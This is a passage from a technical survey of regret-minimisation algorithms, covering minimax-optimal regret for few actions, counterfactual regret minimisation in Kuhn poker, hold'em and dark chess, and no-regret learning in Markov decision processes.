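| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (¾, ¼) | ¼ |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | ½ | (½, ½) | ½ |

The first action has a total payoff of 2, so regret matching has regret 1 and the optimal strategy has regret ¾. Regret matching loses the extra ¼ in the second round, where it moves entirely to the first action after a single success. On other payoff sequences, moving this quickly helps. If the first action succeeds in all three rounds, regret matching has regret ½, while the optimal strategy has regret ¾, as it does on every sequence in which one action succeeds per round.

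### Cover's random walk

The information theorist Thomas Cover solved the two-action game for any number of rounds in the 1960s. In the recursion, Vₖ(g) is the average of its two neighbours, as if a fair coin decided whether the gap grows or shrinks, and a round that starts with a tie adds ½. The minimax-optimal regret is therefore half the expected number of rounds that start with a tie when the gap follows this random walk. With three rounds, the first always starts with a tie and the third starts with one with probability ½, which gives ½ × 1.5 = ¾.

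Gravin and colleagues reach the same number from the opponent's side. If the opponent tosses a fair coin in each round to decide which action pays, every player earns T/2 on average. The better action earns T/2 plus half the final gap. No strategy can have an expected regret below half the expected gap, which for large T is close to

√(T/(2π)) ≈ 0.4·√T.

After 100 rounds the exact value is 3.98.

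Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, give the player's probabilities in terms of the same walk. If S is the position of a fair random walk after as many steps as there are rounds after the current one, the trailing action gets probability

P(S > g) + ½·P(S = g).

The best strategy plays the trailing action with the probability that it would overtake the leader if coin tosses decided the remaining rounds, with ties split evenly. In a game of 100 rounds with a gap of 5, that probability is about 0.24 in round 50 but only 0.055 in round 90. Regret matching's choices do not depend on the number of rounds left.

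Over many rounds, regret matching can have about two and a half times the regret of the optimal strategy. With two actions, the regrets of a round are (ℓ(1) − ℓ(2))·(x(2), −x(1)), a vector of length at most 1, so the total regret is at most √T. In a long game, an opponent can force regret close to this bound by giving the payoff to the first action in round 1, then to the second action whenever the second action's accumulated regret is below 1 and to the first action otherwise. The second action's regret stays below 2, so the first action's regret accounts for nearly all the length of the accumulated regret vector.

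Cover's method takes on the order of T² steps to fill in its table, and it assumes that exactly one action gives a nonzero payoff in each round. Greenstreet and colleagues replaced the random walk with its continuous-time limit, Brownian motion. Their strategy takes constant time per round, accepts any payoffs between 0 and 1 and has a regret of at most √(T/(2π)) + 1.3, but it still needs T in advance. They also cite a 2020 result that the best regret bound a player can guarantee after every round t, without knowing when the game will end, is about 0.65·√t. This is the fairer comparison for regret matching, whose bound also holds after every round.

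### Three or more actions

With more actions, the opponent has to choose which actions to reward in each state. Gravin and colleagues proved that some optimal opponent always gives every action the same expected payoff, so its only aim is to spread out the actions' total payoffs. They solved the three-action game when it ends with a fixed probability δ after each round. They also conjectured that an opponent called the comb is asymptotically optimal for any number of actions. The comb ranks the actions by their totals and rewards either all odd ranks or all even ranks, each with probability ½.

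Most later progress came from replacing the recursion with a differential equation that describes very long games, a method that Nadejda Drenska and Robert Kohn introduced. Let U(τ, x) be the rescaled regret with time τ left and regret vector x. Then

∂U/∂τ = ½ · max_v vᵀ(∇²U)v, with U(0, x) = the largest entry of x.

Here ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives, and v is a list of zeros and ones that marks a group of actions. The opponent rewards either this group or all the other actions, each with probability ½. The two cases cancel to first order, so only the curvature of U matters, and the opponent chooses the group that makes this curvature largest. The player takes action i with probability ∂U/∂xᵢ.

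Researchers have proved that the comb is optimal in this limit for up to four actions. Calder and Drenska solved the equation for five actions and a game of random length in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (September 2026). Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos independently found the same formula in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (2026). The best opponent rewards either the actions ranked first and third or those ranked second, fourth and fifth. The comb, which groups the fifth action with the first and third, does equally well only in states where the top two actions are tied and the next two are also tied.

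The conjecture concerns games that start with all actions tied, which is such a state, so this result does not by itself refute it. Calder and Drenska have announced a separate proof that the comb also fails from a tied start. For a fixed number of rounds T, *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) finds a minimax-optimal regret of 45π^{3/2}/(256√2)·√T, about 0.692·√T.

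The next table gives the regret per √T for long games. The Hedge column is √(ln n / 2). Hedge guarantees regret no higher than this with a well-chosen learning rate, and an opponent can force it to approach this value when the rate is fixed or decreasing. The last column uses a bound of n − 1 on the squared length of a round's regrets, slightly less than the n in the earlier bound for regret matching.

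| Actions | Minimax-optimal | Hedge | Bound for regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.589 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.532 | 0.741 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.833 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 2.00 |

For six or more actions, no exact solution is known, and nobody has yet identified the optimal opponent. In *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, Calder and Drenska (2026) proved that no opponent that uses only the ranking of the actions, and ignores the gaps between them, is optimal in every state. For six actions and random length, they list bounds that put the minimax-optimal regret between about 0.615/√δ and 0.706/√δ, compared with 0.613/√δ for five actions. Hedge becomes optimal as the numbers of actions and rounds both grow, so the optimal strategy improves on Hedge most when there are few actions.

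### Dynamic programming on sets of guarantees

The recursion has no starting point in a game without a last round. Value iteration avoids this problem in an MDP by discounting later rewards. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Repeated Games with Vector Losses* (Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand, 2016) likewise uses a discount factor γ in repeated games where each round produces a vector of losses. In the regret game, these losses are the round's regrets.

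A guarantee is a list of upper bounds, one per coordinate, that a single strategy meets against every opponent. The Pareto frontier is the set of guarantees in which no bound can be lowered without raising another. The player needs the whole frontier, even if only the largest regret matters in the end. For example, after a round in which the first action yielded a payoff, the player mainly has to limit further regret toward that action, and so needs a strategy that favours that coordinate over the others.

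Suppose the player already knows the frontier for the rounds after the current one. The player then chooses a mixed action x and, for each action b of the opponent, a point q(b) on this frontier to aim for next. Coordinate i of the resulting guarantee is

max_b [ rᵢ(x, b) + γ·qᵢ(b) ],

where rᵢ(x, b) is the expected loss in this round. The dynamic-programming operator collects these guarantees for all possible choices and keeps those that no other guarantee improves on. Each application multiplies the distance between two frontiers by at most γ, just as a sweep of value iteration does with the error in a table of Q-values. Repeated application therefore converges to a unique fixed point, which is the frontier of the infinite game. The player's state is the point on the frontier that the player is currently aiming for, and it moves to q(b) after the opponent's action b.

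For two actions, exactly one of which pays 1 in any given round, and γ = ½, Kamble and colleagues solved the fixed-point equation exactly. The frontier consists of the points (z, z + 2 − 2√(2z)) for z between 0 and 2. The smallest worst-case regret is at (½, ½). The strategy that achieves it splits evenly in the first round, then always takes the action that paid in that round. The regret against that action stays at ½. After the first round, the other action is ½ behind the player and can gain at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 from then on, so the regret against it is also at most ½. This works because the first round counts as much as all later rounds together.

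In most games the frontier has no such formula, so Kamble and colleagues approximate it. They start from the single point zero and apply the operator repeatedly, but after each step they keep only the points where the new frontier meets a finite grid of lines. Each of these points takes one linear program. If the total losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error after m steps with grid spacing 1/N is at most

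(1/N)·(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ) + γᵐ.

The second term vanishes quickly, so the grid causes most of the error. The result is a lookup table with one entry per grid line, which the player uses to decide how to play and where to move next.

Kamble and colleagues compared these tables with Hedge in 10,000 simulated games of 100 rounds each. With two actions and γ = 0.8, they computed that the minimax-optimal regret is at most 0.69, and Hedge's guarantee is 0.98. Against an opponent who tended to reward the same action in each of the first seven rounds and then alternated, Hedge's average regret was well above 0.69, but the computed strategy's was not. At γ = 0.9, Hedge came close to the computed bound of 0.93. Against an opponent who rewarded a random action, the methods did about equally well. A table with 21 entries performed about as well as one with 203.

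The evidence for three actions is weaker. The computed strategy clearly beat Hedge against an opponent who favoured one action throughout, and did about as well as Hedge against two other opponents. But the grid used to compute it was coarse, and at γ = 0.9 the error bound guarantees only that the minimax-optimal regret is at most 2.46, although the computed value was 1.24. The worst opponent for this discounted game is unknown, so the simulations cannot show how any of these strategies would do against it. The simulations also did not include regret matching.

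### What the optimum costs

Gravin and colleagues estimate that the size of the exact recursion for n actions and T rounds is on the order of Tⁿ. For 100 rounds, that is 10,000 with two actions, 10 billion with five and 10²⁰ with ten. The work for the grid method also grows rapidly with the number of actions. With 20 intervals per dimension, it needs 1,321 linear programs per step for three actions and about 8 trillion for ten. Regret matching needs only a few additions and one division per action in each round.

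The optimal strategy also requires knowing T or γ, and the range of the payoffs. Suppose a player prepares for 100 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, but the payoff vector is (0.01, 0) in every round. Under the continuous-time formula of Greenstreet and colleagues, the player stays close to an even split for most of the game, because a cumulative gap of 0.3 or 0.5 is small on that scale, and ends with a regret of about 0.45. Regret matching moves entirely to the first action after one round and has a regret of 0.005.

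## Decision trees with full memory: counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching handles one choice per round. In many games a round contains several choices, and the player learns something between them. A poker player who checks, for example, may then have to respond to a bet. The player could treat every complete plan for a hand as a single action and apply regret matching to the plans, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and 30 yes-or-no decisions give more than a billion. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which instead runs a separate regret matcher at each decision and so stores only 60 regrets for the same 30 decisions.

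### The player's tree

Kuhn poker is a standard small example. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts 1 in the pot and gets one card. Player 1 checks or bets 1. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 checks or bets 1, and if player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

For player 1, the game is a tree-form decision problem, which alternates between points where the player acts and points where the player observes something. Player 1 sees a card, checks or bets, and after a check sees what player 2 does. This gives six decision points, two for each card. Each decision point corresponds to an information set, a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart. With a Queen, player 1 does not know whether player 2 holds the Jack or the King, so must use the same action probabilities in both positions.

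A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they did or learned. Formally, any two positions in the same information set must have the same sequence of the player's own earlier actions (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). Branches that start with different actions therefore never lead to the same decision point, and the proof behind CFR depends on this.

### Why backward induction fails with hidden cards

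Backward induction is dynamic programming on a game tree, from the last moves to the first. It works in chess, where both players see the whole position and the best continuation depends only on that position.

Suppose player 1 holds the Queen in Kuhn poker, has checked, and now faces a bet. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King. If player 2 bets with every King and with a fraction β of Jacks, a bet comes from a Jack with probability β/(1+β). Calling is better than folding if this probability is above ¼, that is, if β > ⅓. So player 1 cannot evaluate this last decision without knowing β, which player 2 chose earlier. But the best β depends on how often player 1 calls, so neither decision can be solved before the other.

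Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, point to the further difficulty that a player's best action in one state can depend on what the same player does in a different state. This also happens in Kuhn poker. Suppose player 1 always checks with the Queen and checks with a fraction k of Kings. Player 2's bluff with the Jack then breaks even if player 1 calls with the Queen with probability (2 − k)/3, which ranges from ⅓ to ⅔ depending on k. So when player 1 holds the Queen, they can't work out how often to call without also deciding how they would play the King.

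### One round of CFR

CFR avoids the circle by giving both players a complete provisional strategy in every round. All probabilities in the tree are then known, and every decision has a definite value against the current strategies. In each round the algorithm does the following for each player:

1. Get the current distribution at every information set from its regret matcher.
2. Walk down the tree and compute how likely each position is. The algorithm keeps the probability that comes from the player's own actions separate from the probability that comes from chance and the opponent. The latter is the counterfactual reach probability, the chance of arriving at the position if the player did everything possible to get there.
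3. Walk up the tree and compute the expected payoff of each position under the current strategies. The counterfactual value of an action at an information set is its expected payoff in each position of the set, multiplied by that position's counterfactual reach probability and added up.
4. Pass the counterfactual values at each information set to its regret matcher as the payoff vector of the round.

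As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes, one traversal of the tree is enough for all of this.

In the first iteration on Kuhn poker, both players choose each action with equal probability. Player 1 holds the Queen, has checked, and now faces a bet. Each of the six deals has probability 1/6 and player 2 bets half the time, so the positions where player 2 holds the Jack or the King each have counterfactual reach probability 1/12. Folding is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6 and calling is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. The average under player 1's current strategy is −1/12, so the regrets are −1/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling, and in the next iteration player 1 always calls here.

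Counterfactual values leave out the player's own probability of reaching the information set so that the regret matcher there keeps learning even while the player avoids it. Otherwise, a player who stopped visiting part of the tree because of bad play there would never find out that better play would make it worth visiting.

When the two players have opposed interests, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, as in matrix games. The average strategy at an information set must weight each round by the player's own probability of reaching the set in that round.

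### A tree with two levels

In the following example, a player at point A either stops or continues to point B, where the choices are up and down. The payoff for stopping is always 1, while the payoffs for up and down change from round to round. All payoffs already include the counterfactual reach probabilities.

| Round | Up and down pay | Plays at A (stop, continue) | Plays at B (up, down) | Value of B | Player earns | Regrets at A so far | Regrets at B so far |
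|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 2 | 1.5 | (−½, ½) | (2, −2) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (½, ½) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 2 | 1.5 | (0, 1) | (4, 0) |

In round 1 the value of B is the average of 4 and 0, so the payoff vector at A is (1, 2). The player earns 1.5, and the regrets at A are −½ and ½. At B, the payoff of up is 2 above the average and the payoff of down is 2 below it.

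After three rounds the player has earned 3. Always stopping would also have earned 3, always continuing and going down would have earned 4, and always continuing and going up would have earned 8. The total regret is therefore 5, which equals the regret of 1 for continuing at A plus the regret of 4 for going up at B.

In the same example, the average strategy at B needs to weight each round by the player's probability of reaching B. These probabilities were ½, 1 and ½, and the player went up at B with probabilities ½, 1 and ½, so the weighted average for up is (¼ + 1 + ¼)/2 = ¾. The average probability of continuing is ⅔, so the player continues and then goes up with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½, which matches the average over the three rounds. With an unweighted average of ⅔ at B, that probability would be only 4/9.

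### The decomposition

The sum in the example is a case of a general result that Zinkevich and colleagues proved in 2007. The shorter proof below is from *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2018).

Write qₜ(j, a) for the counterfactual value of action a at decision point j in round t, and Vₜ(j) for the average of these values under the player's distribution at j. Let ℓₜ(j, a) be what the action pays if the player makes no further decision, and C(j, a) the set of decision points that can come next. Then

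qₜ(j, a) = ℓₜ(j, a) + Σ_{j′ in C(j, a)} Vₜ(j′).

The local regret of action a at j is r(j, a) = Σₜ [qₜ(j, a) − Vₜ(j)]. The regret R(j) for the whole branch starting at j is the total that the best fixed plan for the branch would have earned over all rounds, minus Σₜ Vₜ(j).

A fixed plan for the branch consists of an action a at j and a plan for each branch that starts in C(j, a). Under perfect recall these later branches have no decision points in common, so the player can choose the best plan for each of them separately. By the definition of R, the best plan for the branch at j′ earns Σₜ Vₜ(j′) + R(j′). The best plan for the branch at j therefore earns

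maxₐ { Σₜ ℓₜ(j, a) + Σ_{j′} [Σₜ Vₜ(j′) + R(j′)] } = maxₐ { Σₜ qₜ(j, a) + Σ_{j′} R(j′) }.

Subtracting Σₜ Vₜ(j) from both sides gives

R(j) = maxₐ { r(j, a) + Σ_{j′ in C(j, a)} R(j′) }.

This equation holds at every decision point, from the root to the last ones. The total regret is therefore the sum of the local regrets of the best plan's actions, over the points that those actions allow the player to reach. In the example, R(A) is the larger of 0 for stopping and 1 + 4 for continuing. Replacing each local regret by the largest one at its point, and adding the remaining points wherever their regret is positive, can only raise the sum:

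Regret(T) ≤ Σⱼ [maxₐ r(j, a)]⁺.

If all local regrets grow more slowly than T, so does the total regret. The proof does not require regret matching, so any no-regret rule works at the decision points. Farina and colleagues extended the argument to penalties and lower limits on the player's probabilities.

With regret matching, each local regret is at most L√(nT), where L is the range of the payoffs and n the largest number of actions. Hence

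Regret(T)/T ≤ L · (number of information sets) · √n/√T.

### Averages instead of maxima

Like backward induction, the upward pass computes the value of each point from the values of the points after it. Backward induction gives each point the value of its best action, whereas CFR gives it the average value of its actions under the player's current distribution.

A small change to the example shows why B's value should not be the payoff of the round's best action. Suppose stopping earns 3, and at B the opponent always assigns a payoff of 4 to the action the player is less likely to take and 0 to the other. Continuing then has an expected payoff of at most 2, so CFR gives B a value of at most 2, and the player stops from round 2 on. If B's value were instead the payoff of the round's best action, it would be 4 in every round, which the player could guarantee only by choosing after seeing the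 payoffs. The player would then always continue after round 1 and earn at least 1 less per round than by stopping.

If the payoffs stay the same in every round, the two calculations converge. With (4, 0) at B throughout, CFR plays up from round 2 on, so B then has the value 4, as under backward induction.

### Poker

In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues studied heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. It has about 9 × 10¹⁷ positions, too many to store. They grouped similar card sequences into ten buckets per betting round, which left 1.65 × 10¹² positions and 57 million information sets. The reduced game was about a hundred times larger than any version earlier methods had solved.

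Instead of going through the whole tree, each iteration drew one sequence of buckets at random and updated only the 6,378 information sets possible with it. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, an ideal opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The general bound is too loose to explain this result, because with the number of information sets in the whole tree it exceeds the range of payoffs more than a thousandfold. Zinkevich and colleagues also derived a tighter bound for poker that doesn't depend on the number of buckets.

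The figure of 2.2 applies only to opponents who play within the same buckets, so Zinkevich and colleagues also ran matches in the full game. The ten-bucket strategy beat the five-bucket strategy by 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand. An eight-bucket strategy beat all four of the programs they tested from the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition.

In 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin essentially solved the full game of heads-up limit hold'em with CFR+, which uses RM+ at each information set, updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors. Against the resulting strategy, an ideal opponent could win just under one thousandth of a big blind (equal to a small bet in this game) per hand.

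No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, is far larger. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of the two-player game against four top professionals in January 2017 and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In 2019 their program Pluribus played 10,000 hands at six-player tables with five professionals and won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The Pluribus result relies more on empirical evidence, because CFR is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with more than two players.

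Both programs computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and refined it during play. The advance computation could not traverse the full tree, so it relied on sampling. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, the most popular method of this kind is Monte Carlo CFR, which estimates counterfactual values from sampled parts of the tree.

### Dark chess

In Fog of War chess, or dark chess, a player sees only the squares their own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. Refining a strategy during play is harder in dark chess than in poker. The poker programs list every position compatible with the players' common knowledge. In two-player hold'em there are at most 1.6 million of these, but in dark chess there can be 10¹⁸.

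Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro drops positions that are irrelevant if the players reason only a few steps about each other's knowledge. Before each move it does the following:

- It keeps a list of all positions consistent with its own observations, usually at most a million, and samples a few hundred of them.
- It builds a game tree from these positions and runs CFR with predictive RM+ on it. Meanwhile, other threads extend the tree where the current strategies lead, and the chess engine Stockfish estimates the value of new positions.
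- It draws a move from at most three of the most probable ones.

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying strength. It then won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player on chess.com. It ran on consumer hardware.

The theory does not cover two parts of the method. Dropping positions can in principle remove something relevant to the decision. Obscuro also plays the last strategy that CFR computed, although only the average strategy is guaranteed to converge. Li and Huang note that the last iterate of CFR diverges even on rock-paper-scissors. The matches show that the program works as a whole. Obscuro still scored 55% against the previous program when a crude evaluation function replaced Stockfish's, so its strength does not come only from the chess engine.

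### Variants from 2026

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to rewrite CFR. Their system, AlphaEvolve, repeatedly prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to modify the code for accumulating regrets, turning them into probabilities, and adding strategies to the average. It kept the versions that came closest to equilibrium after 1,000 iterations on four small games. They tested the resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, on these four training games and 14 others. It came closer to equilibrium than all seven human-designed variants on 15 of the 18 games and was in the top three on the rest.

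Li and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. Three did:

- The average leaves out the first 500 iterations.
- Negative regrets fade faster than in discounted regret matching. The exponent is −0.1, where Brown and Sandholm recommend 0. With their formula, a negative regret would keep about a third of its size in round 1,000, instead of half.
- The probabilities depend on predicted regrets raised to the power 1.5.

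A simplified algorithm with only these parts, WOP-CFR, typically ended about six times as far from equilibrium as VAD-CFR on the training games but about a quarter closer on the other games. Much of VAD-CFR's complexity was therefore specific to the training games. The 500-iteration delay may also be specific to the test, since it is half of the 1,000 iterations after which the system scored each candidate.

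Other work from 2026 concerns guarantees. IREG-PRM+, the predictive rule that keeps the regret vector from shrinking, has bounded regret in matrix games because the sum of the two players' regrets is never negative. For CFR, the decomposition gives a similar inequality for the local regrets against an equilibrium strategy, with each regret weighted by the probability that the equilibrium player's own actions lead to that information set. Zhang and colleagues proved that the total regret stays bounded if some equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Sullins and Kash need only an equilibrium whose own actions reach every information set with positive probability. An information set with weight zero drops out of the inequality, so the argument does not bound the regret there. The condition can fail in games where good players rule out whole lines of play.

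Li and Huang used the length of the regret vectors to monitor progress toward equilibrium, because measuring the distance exactly requires an extra pass through the tree to compute each player's best response. On Kuhn poker and the larger Leduc poker, the growth of the regret vectors had a correlation above 0.99 with this distance on a logarithmic scale, so the program could do the exact check about a hundred times less often.

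### One approachability game for the whole tree

CFR solves a small approachability game at each information set. In *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes*, Chakrabarti, Grand-Clément and Kroer (2024) asked whether solving a single game for the whole tree would work better.

The first step is to write the player's strategy as a single vector x. It has an entry for every action at every decision point, equal to the product of the player's own probabilities up to and including that action, and an extra first entry that is always 1. In the two-level example, equal probabilities everywhere give (1, ½, ½, ¼, ¼), where the last four entries are for stop, continue, up and down. The entries at each decision point add up to the entry of the action that leads there. The set of all such vectors is a convex polytope called the treeplex. The expected payoff is the inner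 product ⟨x, ℓ⟩, where ℓ lists each action's direct payoff.

The vector payoff of the round is

f = ℓ − ⟨x, ℓ⟩·(1, 0, …, 0).

Since every strategy z has first entry 1, ⟨z, f⟩ = ⟨z, ℓ⟩ − ⟨x, ℓ⟩, which is the round's regret against z. The player therefore needs to subtract the earnings ⟨x, ℓ⟩ only from the first entry of ℓ. In the simplex, the player subtracts them from every entry, because the probabilities there add up to 1.

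The player keeps a record R that is always a non-negative multiple of some strategy, and plays R divided by its first entry. As in regret matching, ⟨R, f⟩ = 0 for any payoffs, so the length of R grows at most like √T. To update R, the player adds f and moves to the nearest vector that is again a non-negative multiple of a strategy. After round 1 of the example, f = (−1.5, 1, 0, 4, 0) and the nearest such vector is (5/6, 0, 5/6, 5/6, 0), so the player continues and goes up for certain in round 2, as with CFR.

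On a simplex, this method is RM+. Its predictive version for trees, PTB+, has no step size to tune, and the average strategies converge at rate 1/√T. A smoothed version that keeps the first entry of R above a floor converges at rate 1/T but needs a step size. Chakrabarti and colleagues call it the first approachability-based method with that rate for games on trees.

The experiments used Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. Among the whole-tree methods, PTB+ was the best or close to it in every game, ahead of the smoothed version, which has a better guaranteed rate. But CFR with predictive RM+ beat PTB+, often by a wide margin, and also beat a form of mirror descent with a guaranteed rate of 1/T. No method had the best last iterates in all five games.

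Chakrabarti and colleagues had expected PTB+ to match CFR, since both use predictions, have no step size and come from approachability. They attribute the difference to scale. Entries of x deep in the tree are products of many probabilities and can be much smaller than those near the root. A change of step size leaves PTB+'s play the same only if the change is uniform across the tree, while CFR with regret matching in effect has a separate step size at every information set, and none of them affects the play. Tuning these step sizes by hand would be impractical in their version of Goofspiel, which has 5.3 million actions. The experiments show that an approachability method without a step size can be slower than CFR, but they do not isolate scale as the cause.

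## Planning in a Markov decision process with one regret game per state

Counterfactual regret minimisation needs every game to end and every player to have perfect recall. A Markov decision process need not meet either condition, because a player can return to the same state forever and reach it by many paths. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2019) introduced local no-regret learning, which still uses a separate no-regret learner at each decision but takes the payoffs from a table of Q-values, so the game no longer has to end. In 2020, Li and colleagues studied the version in which every learner uses regret matching, and named it Blackwell value iteration because each state then has its own approachability game.

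### One learner per state

The player knows the transition probabilities P and the rewards r, as in dynamic programming. Every state s has a learner that holds a distribution πₖ(s) over the actions. The planner starts with equal probabilities and a table Q₀, which can be anything and is zero here. In sweep k, the planner does the following:

1. Each learner receives its state's row of the table, Qₖ(s, ·), as the payoff vector. It earns Eₖ(s) = Σₐ πₖ(s, a)·Qₖ(s, a).
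2. The learner adds the regrets Qₖ(s, a) − Eₖ(s) to its record and computes πₖ₊₁(s).
3. The planner makes the next table:

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Eₖ(s′).

Value iteration differs from this update only in using the largest entry of row s′ in place of Eₖ(s′). The table Qₖ describes a player who uses the newest distributions for the next move and progressively older ones for later moves, so poor early distributions affect the table for a while. Their influence shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep.

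The approachability game at state s is the regret game whose payoff vector is the row Qₖ(s, ·). Li and colleagues note that Blackwell strategies built from gradient descent or mirror descent would also work.

### A two-state example

Suppose the discount factor is γ = ½. In state A, "stay" gives a reward of 1 and leads back to A, while "go" gives 0 and leads to B. State B has a single action, which gives 3 and leads back to B. Being in B is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, so going from A is worth ½·6 = 3. Staying once and then going is worth 1 + ½·3 = 2.5, so the player should go immediately.

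With regret matching, the first sweeps are:

| Sweep k | Qₖ(A, stay) | Qₖ(A, go) | Qₖ(B) | Probability of "go" | Accumulated regrets (stay, go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | ½ | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | (0.5, −0.25) |
| 3 | 1.625 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 0 | (0.5, 0.375) |
| 4 | 1.813 | 2.625 | 5.625 | 0.43 | (0.15, 0.84) |
| 5 | 2.080 | 2.813 | 5.813 | 0.85 | (−0.47, 0.95) |
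| 6 | 2.350 | 2.906 | 5.906 | 1 | (−1.02, 0.95) |

In sweep 1, the row for A does not yet reflect the rewards in B, so "go" looks worthless. From sweep 2 on, "go" has the higher Q-value, but its accumulated regret is still negative, so regret matching stays for two more sweeps. From sweep 6 on, it always goes. RM+ switches to "go" sooner, choosing it with probability ⅓ in sweep 3 and with certainty from sweep 5. In value iteration, the two actions are tied after two sweeps and "go" is ahead from the third.

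After 20 sweeps, the largest error in value iteration's table is 6/2²⁰, about 0.000006. The average of regret matching's tables from sweeps 1 to 20 is off by 0.30. State B is enough to produce this error, even though it offers no choice. Its entry is off by 3 after the first sweep, 1.5 after the second, 0.75 after the third and so on. These errors add up to almost 6, so their average over 20 sweeps is about 0.30. Reducing the largest error to 0.01 takes 600 sweeps for the average and 10 for value iteration.

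### Why the average converges

Kash and colleagues prove that the average table converges to Q⋆. Write F(Q) for the table that one sweep of value iteration makes from Q. Two averages of the first tables are useful:

Mₖ = (Q₀ + … + Qₖ₋₁)/k and M′ₖ = (Q₁ + … + Qₖ)/k.

Averaging the update rule over k sweeps gives

M′ₖ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [E₀(s′) + … + Eₖ₋₁(s′)]/k.

The last factor is what the learner at s′ has earned per round. By the definition of regret, this equals the largest entry of Mₖ in row s′ minus the learner's average regret. If every learner's average regret were zero, M′ₖ would therefore be exactly F(Mₖ). If it lies between −ρₖ and ρₖ, then

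max |M′ₖ − F(Mₖ)| ≤ γ·ρₖ.

The two averages have all but one table in common, so Mₖ − M′ₖ = (Q₀ − Qₖ)/k. With rewards between 0 and 1, every entry of Qₖ lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hence

max |Mₖ − F(Mₖ)| ≤ 1/((1−γ)k) + γ·ρₖ.

So Mₖ nearly solves Bellman's equation. Let e be its largest distance from Q⋆, which solves the equation exactly. F brings any two tables closer by at least a factor of γ, as in the analysis of value iteration, so

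e ≤ max |Mₖ − F(Mₖ)| + max |F(Mₖ) − F(Q⋆)| ≤ 1/((1−γ)k) + γ·ρₖ + γ·e.

Solving for e gives

e ≤ [1/((1−γ)k) + γ·ρₖ] / (1−γ).

The Q-values in one row differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so regret matching has ρₖ = √n/((1−γ)√k) and

e ≤ (1/k + γ·√n/√k) / (1−γ)².

For γ = 0.9 and two actions, this guarantees an error of 0.01 only after about 160 million sweeps. The number is so large mostly because the regret bound covers the worst case. In the two-state example, the learner at A has an accumulated regret of 0.95 after 20 rounds, or 0.048 per round. With this regret per round, and with 6 in place of 1/(1−γ) because the rewards go up to 3, the formula gives 0.65. The true error of M₂₀ is 0.60, twice the earlier 0.30 because M₂₀ includes the initial table of zeros.

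Li and colleagues also assume that in every state the player has an action that keeps all states reachable. The proof above holds without this assumption, which fails in the two-state example because the player can never leave B.

### What happens if regret is negative

The proof bounds the average regret both above and below. A learner with a large negative regret earns more than any fixed action would have, so M′ₖ could end up above F(Mₖ). Kash and colleagues therefore require "no-absolute-regret", meaning that the absolute value of the average regret goes to zero. Follow-the-regularised-leader on the simplex, including its special case exponential weights, satisfies this requirement. They did not know whether regret matching and RM+ satisfy it.

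Regret matching's regret never falls below zero if it starts with equal probabilities, but RM+'s average regret can approach −½ when the best action switches halfway through.

In an MDP with fixed rewards, however, RM+ still converges, because Q⋆ itself limits the tables from above. The learner's earnings are a weighted average of a row, which is never more than the row's largest entry, so Qₖ₊₁ ≤ F(Qₖ) in every entry. Raising an entry of a table can only raise the entries of the next one. Since Q₀ = 0 is at most Q⋆, it follows that

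Q₁ ≤ F(Q₀) ≤ F(Q⋆) = Q⋆,

and likewise for every later table. The average Mₖ can then only be too low. To limit how low, the proof needs only the upper bound on regret, which gives F(Mₖ) − M′ₖ ≤ γ·ρₖ. The remaining steps lead to the same bound on e, now for any no-regret learner. With changing rewards there is no fixed Q⋆ to act as a ceiling, so this shortcut is not available.

### The latest table

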